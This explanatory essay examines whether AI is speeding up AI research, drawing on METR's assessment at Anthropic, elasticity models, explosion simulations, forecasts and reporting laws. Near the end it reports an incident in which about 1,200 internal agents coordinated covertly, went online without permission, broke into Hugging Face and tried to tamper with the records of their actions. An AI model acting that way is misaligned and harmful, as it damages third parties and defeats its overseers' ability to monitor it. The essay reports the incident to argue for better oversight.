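If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, r is about 2.1 and the published conclusion of "not yet" reverses. But if staff are only twice as productive, that conclusion holds even with the faster algorithmic progress.

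In index points, the threshold equals the growth rate of research effort divided by the number of points that better algorithms add each year. The published calibration puts that number at 6.5 × ln(3), or about seven. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, so the calibration implies that algorithms supply half of the gain. If they supplied all of it, the threshold would fall to about 8%, slightly below the observed 9%. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains, which suggests that the published threshold is too high, at least for Anthropic.

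The observed fourfold gain is probably too high as well, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, reported in the company's February risk report, for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic's summary of the survey had counted one missing response as a negative one.

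The fourfold figure also covers only people's work, while research effort includes compute for experiments. If labour has an elasticity of one-third, as in the earlier OpenAI example, making everyone four times as productive raises research effort by only 59%, or about 3% per index point, which is well below both thresholds in the table.

An average over 16 points could hide a recent rise, though. Suppose the first eight points made staff 1.2 times as productive, and the next eight raised that to four times. The last eight points would then have raised productivity by about 15% each, almost exactly the published threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

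The calibration supports an answer of "not yet" for early 2025 to mid-2026, because correcting the most likely errors in the productivity figure would make the estimated feedback weaker. It is a poor guide to late 2026. The result depends on a survey and on a rate of algorithmic progress that nobody outside the AI companies knows well.

### Other estimates of the missing link

Researchers can also estimate the middle elasticity from spending. Cunningham and colleagues suggest treating the AI workforce as K × C^gamma, where K is the inference compute that runs AI researchers and C is capability. Gamma measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the existing one. If developers spend their money efficiently, the elasticity equals gamma multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to this inference.

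Older studies imply a gamma of 0.15 to 0.3. AI-driven research took about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July 2026. If its share of total research spending were similar, each index point would add only about 2% to 4% to research effort. Even with a gamma of 0.3, AI-driven research would have to make up at least half of all research spending to reach the 15% threshold. This makes the loop look much weaker than the staff survey does. But the studies behind gamma are out of date, and a company might take time to increase its spending on AI-driven research after it becomes useful.

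A randomised trial would be better than either method. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

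Because the trial compares two models, it comes closer to measuring the missing elasticity than a comparison between working with and without AI. The gain per index point depends on how far apart the models are. A 1.8-fold gain is about 15% a point if the gap is four points, and about 8% if it is seven. However, the trial covered a single task with an easily measured result. People might gain much less from a better model when they have to decide which problem to work on, or when they spend most of the day waiting for an experiment.

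### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the overall pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

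METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic calculates for its own models, including unreleased ones. Since October 2025, this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

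The latest unreleased models make it much harder to argue that AI progress jumped once, when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in its rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could interpret the evidence that way. The unreleased models also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9 times.

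When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's own benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so scores have little room to rise. A doubling is a reasonable central estimate, but the public figures also fit a considerably smaller speed-up.

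METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought other factors had probably influenced the early part of the speed-up, in late 2025. AI systems were not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

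### What Anthropic removed

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose which findings depended on redacted material.

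The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks, according to Bot Mutiny. These are among the most important inputs to the three-elasticity test. With a reliable rate of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, we could tell whether the threshold was closer to 7% or 15%. But the redacted evidence might not settle everything, since METR says much of it has several plausible interpretations.

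The assessment had other limits. Lorica reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides compute between safety work and making its models more capable. One member of the METR team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also disclosed that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

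Anthropic's estimate was similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

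The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic chose a doubling as a warning threshold. Its safety policy treats progress as dramatically accelerated if it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by July 15, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

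### How much faster must the researchers be working?

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Capability grows with effective compute, which depends on both training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so algorithmic progress is three times as fast. If algorithms had originally contributed two-thirds of the growth, their progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast.

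If labour and experimental compute are equally important, and only labour has increased, tripling algorithmic progress requires nine times as much labour. Cotra uses a speed-up of two to three times for algorithmic progress, which implies four to nine times as much labour. She raises her labour estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, making the new pace harder to maintain. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelve times from the company's internal models.

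The match is less impressive than it seems, because Cotra describes her figure as very uncertain and self-reports of this kind have the same problems as the fourfold survey figure. The match also depends on compute for experiments not having grown faster than before. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but training compute is separate from the compute used for experiments.

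Tadepalli objects that once AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more compute. He estimates that accounting for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's figure of 80% to less than half.

His model, in which labour has an elasticity of 0.55 and research compute 0.45, shows how this could happen. Suppose AI triples effective labour and Anthropic triples its research compute to match, beyond the growth it would have had anyway. Algorithmic progress then triples too, but labour supplies only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If all of METR's 80% came about in this way, AI labour itself would account for about 44% of the total acceleration. (This is a simplified version of the calculation, not Tadepalli's own.)

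AI may have indirectly caused the part of the speed-up that came from extra compute, because Anthropic might never have bought those chips or moved them to research if AI had not improved. But self-sustaining acceleration has to continue without more compute. If Tadepalli is right, more than half of the measured speed-up came from extra compute, so that part is not evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, although it would still count as part of the economic loop.

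The METR assessment is therefore consistent with "not yet". It measured how much faster progress had become while all of Anthropic's resources were growing, whereas Cunningham and colleagues asked what would happen if everything except AI stayed constant. The two sources are also less independent than they look, because Tom Cunningham, the elasticity paper's lead author, works at METR.

### A different result at Google DeepMind

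In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

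Less than two months later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). He meant that AI helps build its successors, which is a much weaker claim than self-sustaining acceleration.

Both statements could be true. Even steady progress requires growing research effort, and AI could supply a large part of that growth without making the index rise any faster. Things may also have changed between October and late November. But the October finding deserves more weight for the period it covers, because it came from a measured trend and the later statement was a remark in an interview.

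Google's result also makes it risky to generalise from Anthropic. The companies may differ in how useful their models are for research, how freely their staff use them, or how much compute they can spare for testing new ideas. Their indices may also differ. METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which covers models from several developers, suggests that the industry has sped up less than Anthropic.

### Why the share of code is a poor measure

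AI writes most of the code at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but only one has measured a clear acceleration. This is not very surprising, because the share of code written by AI leaves out other factors that affect the speed of development.

The share of a company's code that AI writes doesn't measure how much more code the company produces. If AI writes 80% of the code, engineers might be writing as much as before while AI adds four times that amount, making the total five times as large. Or the total might be unchanged, with engineers writing a fifth as much as before and AI writing the rest.

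Writing five times as much code doesn't necessarily mean faster research. If researchers spend a fifth of their time writing code and AI reduces that to nothing, they can work at most 1.25 times as fast, because they still have to choose experiments, wait for them to finish and interpret the results. AI also makes it easy to write code that nobody would previously have bothered with, such as an extra chart or a tool for a single afternoon. Some of that code is useful, but presumably less so than the code people already wrote by hand.

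Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount of code merged per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of just suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. The timing is good evidence that AI caused the increase. But Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

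When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making decisions in AI research, Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This comparison concerns judgement, which matters more to the pace of research than typing does. But choosing well at one point in a project is much easier than running the whole project. Cunningham and colleagues note that models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems.

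OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, but this is harder to interpret. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. The increase shows that OpenAI now finds AI labour useful enough to give it compute that could otherwise go to experiments, but it doesn't measure how much research that labour produces.

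### Longer tasks and the choice of axis

METR tracks how quickly models are improving by measuring their time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

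Those results make it more plausible that AI can do substantial research work, but they don't show why the models improved. Time horizons would lengthen whether the cause was more compute, more human researchers or help from AI itself. The results also come mostly from tasks with clear answers, and a model that can finish a 27-hour programming job may be much less reliable on an open-ended research problem of the same length.

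The choice of axis can also make growth appear to accelerate or hide an acceleration. If a capability index rises by a steady 14 points a year and every five points double the length of task a model can do, task length grows about sevenfold each year. That growth curves sharply upward on an ordinary axis but is a straight line on a logarithmic one. We can't tell from the shape of either curve alone whether AI is speeding up its own development.

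METR's finding at Anthropic avoids the simplest version of this problem, because the index was already roughly straight before its slope increased. But the index's units come from a statistical model, and a different model might stretch or compress the upper end of the scale, which could make a gradual acceleration look larger or smaller. The feedback loop depends on how much each gain in capability adds to research, so a trial that measures research output directly could be more informative than another capability curve.

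If AI improves unevenly, it could speed up its own development without a matching acceleration elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. Better algorithms might keep making AI better at optimising programs with a measurable score while adding little to its ability to run a company or care for a patient.

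The same unevenness could weaken the loop itself. If AI became very good at small, measurable improvements but remained poor at finding new directions for research, test scores might keep rising quickly while the more important discoveries still came at a human pace. Cunningham and colleagues consider this plausible, but they think a narrow system might happen to find a method with much wider uses, such as a way for models to keep learning from a few examples after release.

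## How far could an acceleration go before it ran out?

Even if r is above 1 today, progress may not keep accelerating for long. If algorithmic efficiency has a maximum, only a fixed number of doublings remain. If 30 were left, a company whose r stayed at 2 would use them up by doubling its accumulated research 15 times. More research would then achieve nothing, and r would be zero. So r has to fall below 1 at some point, and the size of the acceleration depends on how much progress comes before that.

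### A simulation with a ceiling

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) adds a ceiling to the standard growth model. The simulation starts when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company's compute stays fixed while its software improves, including its algorithms, data and later training.

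The results depend mainly on four inputs.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial jump in the pace of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Elasticity of the pace to the number of researchers working in parallel | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A year of progress here means a tenfold rise in effective compute. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from software. Their r already allows for the fixed supply of compute, so progress still accelerates when r is above 1. The last input is the penalty for parallel work, and at a value of 0.3, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only 23%.

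Each time software doubles, r falls by the same amount, and it reaches zero at the limit. The acceleration ends when r falls to 1. If r starts at 1.2, that happens one-sixth of the way to the limit. With the limit 11 years of progress away, the acceleration lasts for less than two years' worth of progress. If r starts at 3.6, it lasts for about eight years' worth.

Nobody knows whether r would fall this steadily, and Davidson and Houlden say the assumption could be badly wrong in either direction. If r instead stayed at 1.2 until the last tenfold improvement, the acceleration would continue for 10 of the 11 years' worth of progress.

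With the middle value for every input, the pace rises by at most about a third after the initial jump, then starts to fall. Most of the speed-up in this case therefore comes from the switch to AI researchers, and the feedback loop adds little.

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, drawing inputs at random from these ranges. The table compares their results with the effect of the initial jump alone. Because compute is fixed, software must improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of overall progress in one year.

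| Outcome | Jump needed if the pace then stays constant | Chance of a jump that large | Simulated chance of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in one year | 6-fold | 60% | 57% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 20-fold | 17% | 18% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 18-fold | 21% | 41% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 60-fold | 0% | 12% |

(The two middle columns are new calculations from the assumed range for the jump.)

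The one-year results are almost the same as the chances that the initial jump is large enough. This is partly a coincidence, because a high r speeds up some runs while a low r slows down others. But anyone who doubts that automation would make software progress about eight times as fast has reason to doubt the 57% too. The feedback loop matters much more to the four-month results, which the jump alone can't explain.

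### Which inputs come from data?

The size of the initial jump is mostly a judgement. In one survey, five AI researchers estimated how much this kind of automation would speed up AI progress. Their answers imply a tenfold jump in software progress when they were asked about the total effect, and a 28-fold jump when they were asked about each source of the speed-up separately.

The growth model predicts that the pace of progress would rise 15-fold. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8. Making each one think 30 times as fast multiplies it by a further 30^0.5, or 5.5. The gain from speed is larger because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone else's work. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central estimate of eight, partly because weaker AI systems might already have found some of the easier improvements.

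The estimate of r starts from data and then relies heavily on judgement. Davidson and Houlden began with the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjusted it five times:

- up to 2.8, because training a more capable model is worth more than running extra copies of the old one
- up to 4, to include improvements made after pretraining
- down to 3, because compute for experiments would stop growing
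- down to 1.7, because researchers could no longer look for easy improvements at new hardware scales
- down to 1.2, because software would be closer to its limits by the time AI could do all the research.

Only the fourth adjustment comes directly from comparing two measurements. Efficiency in image recognition doubled every 9 months in one estimate, but every 16 months in another that held capability fixed. Without this adjustment, the final r would be 2.1 instead of 1.2.

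In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) returned to algorithms that help mainly in large training runs. He now thinks they weaken the case for an explosion only slightly, because AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. Growth in scale should therefore account for little of the measured gain. But he is guessing about how companies measure progress, and he wants them to publish the data.

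The most speculative input is how much software can improve before it reaches its limits. A human brain does the equivalent of roughly 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first AI able to automate AI research would take 10^28 operations, so matching the brain's efficiency would be a 10,000-fold improvement. They then estimate how far a learning system could exceed the brain's efficiency.

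The largest possible gain comes from the balance between model size and training data. A brain has about 10^14 connections, but at one data point per second, it takes in only about 10^9 data points in 30 years. Language models train most efficiently with around 20 tokens per parameter. If the same rule applied to brains, a much smaller brain with far more experience could be trained to match a human with 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation.

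This estimate is a huge extrapolation. It implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years, and research fellow James Tillman doubts it in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026).

Davidson and Houlden also guess at gains from better teaching material (3-fold to 300-fold), freedom from the brain's physical constraints (3-fold to 100-fold) and several other sources. Multiplying all the guesses gives an improvement over human learning of between 10^4-fold and 10^14-fold. They reduce the upper figure to 10^10 because they might have counted some gains twice.

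In a public exchange with one of the model's authors, a critic argued that the model had more formal detail than the evidence justified, and that casual readers would think the forecast was better supported than it was. The author agreed that readers could easily make this mistake and added more warnings, but defended using a precise model because it makes the assumptions visible and lets other people change them.

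The percentages shouldn't be taken literally, but changing the inputs shows which results are sensitive to the assumptions. In another version of the simulation, AI's contribution grows gradually over five years, r starts at 1.7, and the limits are 14 years of progress away. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changes, at 59%, but the chance of ten rises to 32%.

### When AI speeds up only part of the work

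An acceleration could also end long before software as a whole reached its limits. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will very likely help more with some parts of model training than with others, which could cause temporary "growth spurts". In one of their examples, training requires two processes whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

A is overall algorithmic efficiency, and A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two processes. The table shows how much A rises if AI can improve only the second process, depending on the share of the original compute that process used.

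| Improvement in the second process | Rise in A if it used 50% of compute | Rise in A if it used 90% of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 5.3-fold |
| 100-fold | 1.98-fold | 9.2-fold |
| Unlimited | 2-fold | 10-fold |

If the second process used 90% of the compute, a 1% improvement in it at first raises overall efficiency by about 0.9%. After a 100-fold improvement, another 1% raises overall efficiency by only 0.08%, because the first process now uses nearly all the remaining compute. The feedback loop is then about 11 times weaker, even if the second process is still as easy to improve.

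Some processes also have low limits on how much they can improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. A kernel that runs at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, such as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new architectures, where a proper test can require an expensive training run. An acceleration that stalled could resume if AI learned to improve the process holding it back. While progress was accelerating, though, researchers couldn't tell from its pace alone whether the acceleration would last.

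### Better at research, but at what else?

Cunningham and colleagues add a term to their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. The term measures how the effect of better algorithms on broad capabilities changes as algorithms improve. They use it to show when algorithmic progress could accelerate without a similar acceleration in broad capabilities.

Suppose the elasticities in the research loop add up to 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1 needed for algorithmic progress to accelerate, but each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency makes further gains 0.3% less effective at improving broad capabilities. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3, or 0.9, which is below the threshold. Each doubling of efficiency speeds up algorithmic progress by about 15% but slows the growth of broad capabilities by about 7%.

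This could happen if AI improved fastest at tasks whose answers are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that such an acceleration might bring solutions to long-standing problems in mathematics and breakthroughs in computational chemistry, while progress in messier fields remained slow.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects much wider effects. He points to AI's rapid gains in fields where results can be checked, and thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months. After that, he expects enough progress in a single year for AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

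The first part of this argument is more convincing than the second, which assumes that better algorithms will keep improving broad capabilities. Davidson also says in the Forethought podcast that he doesn't think it would stop an explosion if AI excelled in the laboratory but not in the real world.

### What forecasters expect

METR (2025) asked eight people with experience of AI research or forecasting, and ten "superforecasters" with outstanding records on other questions, to estimate the chance that AI progress would triple in pace. This meant that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median estimate was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%.

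These answers are compatible with Davidson and Houlden's 57% estimate, which applies only if AI has already taken over AI research. A forecaster who thought full automation had a one-in-three chance of arriving early enough, and otherwise agreed with them, would put the overall chance at about 19%.

The two groups' forecasts were closer when METR asked them to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects. The experts' median was then 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether AI would soon be able to do such projects.

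The experts and superforecasters still disagreed strongly about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when they assumed that the pace of AI progress had tripled, partly because the superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects. METR warns that the sample was small and that some participants may have misunderstood the definition of a tripling.

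Since then, METR has estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. The last two-year period before 2029 begins at the start of 2027. If progress started that period at twice the old pace and rose steadily to four times by the end of 2028, it would average three times the old pace. The comparison is rough because METR measured Anthropic's speed-up against a later period than the forecasters used. Still, a tripling looks much more plausible than it did in August 2025.

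The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, reacted strongly to the same estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" by the end of 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define its arrival roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

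They calculate that AI alone has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a large effect by November at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive model. When they kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

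The February date is the least reliable of these because it comes from rare runs of a model that had just made a poor prediction. Lifland and colleagues also found that the date was later when they required the runs to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

All these dates are sensitive to evidence from one company. METR's estimate from multiple companies is lower, at 1.4. If AI accounted for 80% of that on a logarithmic scale, it would contribute a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.7, and the latest evidence would be much less surprising.

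The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed direction more than once. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured progress was about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. But by April, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Changes this large suggest that the next good measurement could move the dates a lot again.

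The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan does not expect such a leap. He argues that AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, yet they release products only moderately faster and the benefits to users remain unclear. Even if AI could do every task that people know how to specify, he thinks humans would still be needed for the essential but hard-to-define work between those tasks.

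METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence against the idea that automating tasks leaves the overall pace of AI progress almost unchanged. But they mostly concern well-specified tasks, the kind Narayanan expects AI to take over. A stronger test of his view would be whether AI can choose a research direction, carry out a month-long project and recognise when to abandon it, all without human help.

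## What would regulators need to measure, and do present laws require it?

AI companies could settle much of the disagreement about returns with figures from their own accounts and training logs. Outsiders have had to reconstruct those figures from salary data, chip prices and benchmark scores. When Anthropic gave METR internal access, the company redacted its estimates of algorithmic progress.

Some of the best public information, such as MiniMax's and Z.ai's spending on research compute, has come from stock market filings, which companies write for investors. Cotra reports that Anthropic wrote in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Based on her reading of METR's assessment, she thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold.

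### The missing figures

Cunningham and colleagues listed data that companies could collect and feasibly share. They think the three most important gaps are how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how the companies divide their research spending, and how much AI contributes to research.

| What a company could report | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Yearly research spending on staff, experiments and internal inference | How fast research effort has grown, and so the value of r |
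| Training compute of each model since 2024 | How fast algorithmic efficiency has grown |
| Share of technical advances made by AI | How much of the research effort AI supplies |
| Change in research speed with each new model | Whether better models add enough research to sustain an acceleration |
| Efficiency gains at several sizes of training run | Whether progress would continue without more training compute |
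| Progress of teams given extra compute or extra labour | Whether a shortage of chips would hold back AI researchers |

The spending split matters because each input to research effort is weighted by its share of the budget. Suppose that in a year a company doubles its research staff, triples its compute for experiments and runs ten times as much inference for AI researchers. If the three inputs take 30%, 60% and 10% of spending, research effort triples. If they take 20%, 40% and 40%, it grows about 4.5-fold. If algorithmic efficiency triples in both cases, r is 1 in the first and 0.73 in the second.

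A company could instead report its total research spending, but the total would need adjusting for price changes. Suppose spending rises fourfold while compute, which makes up 70% of the budget, halves in price and wages rise by 20%. Research effort has then grown about sixfold. Cunningham and colleagues found no suitable price index for AI research, so they suggest that companies construct their own.

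Training compute is the simplest item on the list, and reporting it would remove a lot of uncertainty, because outsiders now have to guess how much of the recent rise in capability came from extra compute.

The share of advances made by AI is harder to define. Suppose AI systems find 90 improvements that each cut the compute needed for training by 0.5%, while people find ten that each cut it by 10%. AI would then have made 90% of the advances but only about 30% of the total efficiency gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. A regulator would need to know the size of each advance as well as the number of advances.

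To measure how research speed changes with each new model, a company could give the model to a random half of its teams a few weeks before the rest. Cunningham and colleagues call for such a trial, which METR has so far piloted on a single task. If a company repeated the trial with every major model, regulators could see whether the gain in research speed per index point was approaching the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

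A company would also have to report the size of the training run it used to measure its efficiency gains, since some methods help mainly in large runs. Davidson wants companies to publish data on this.

### What companies report voluntarily

Anthropic now publishes measurements of how much research its AI systems do, how well people can oversee them, and where its compute goes. Chan and colleagues report in their paper on intelligence explosions that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Like the share of code written by AI, this figure doesn't measure how much faster the research went.

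*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI has published figures on how quickly it runs experiments, how often AI systems complete tasks and how often people have to step in. It adds that neither OpenAI nor the other company it discusses has said what value of these metrics would trigger limits.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics and describes how each could mislead. For example, automating research might reduce the number of researchers a company needs, but headcount might rise until quite late, because people could become more valuable shortly before full automation, when each of them directs many AI systems. Staff surveys could understate the time AI saves, because researchers may stop reporting savings on a task once they no longer think of it as part of their job.

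The paper recommends combining metrics for this reason. It also covers oversight, which estimates of r leave out. One proposal is to record what share of AI-written code and analysis turns out to have defects, and how long people take to find them. If AI were making more high-stakes decisions while defects were increasing, regulators would have reason to worry even if the pace of progress had not changed.

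### What the laws require

Present laws require very little of this. Chan and colleagues conclude that mandatory reporting rules either cover AI research inside companies poorly or don't specify which indicators a company must report. Their paper calls for standardised reporting, and its co-authors include people at two of the companies concerned: Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

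California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses developers' internal use of their own models. It applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. But a company could comply without revealing how it divides its research spending or how much faster its research has become.

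New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. Audits could make reported figures more trustworthy, but they wouldn't supply the missing figures unless companies had to produce them.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that poses a systemic risk, and requires the developer to assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents. Developers must also record the compute they used for training and give the record to the EU's AI Office on request. This would give regulators, but not the public, one of the missing figures.

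However, the Act mainly applies to models that companies place on the EU market and exempts research and development before that point, so it is unclear how far it covers a model that a company uses only for its own research. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities developers should consider when assessing risks. Testing a model for that ability is useful, but it doesn't show how much the company already relies on the model for AI research.

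A recent incident shows why models used inside companies matter. OpenAI had assigned roughly 1,200 internal AI agents to separate cybersecurity tests. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left this incident outside regulation, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

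### Why a compute threshold goes out of date

Training compute is a practical measure for lawmakers to use because a company knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts, but can't fully test the model's abilities until afterwards.

A fixed compute threshold can miss dangerous models as algorithms improve, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given capability. If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to reach today and algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the same capability will take about 4 × 10^24 operations in three years, which is below even the European threshold.

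If companies keep making their training runs larger, more models will cross a fixed threshold each year. But the threshold covers a shrinking share of the models at any given level of capability.

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that this count includes reinforcement learning and other later training. So the models didn't fall below the 10^26 threshold just because Anthropic left out part of their training.

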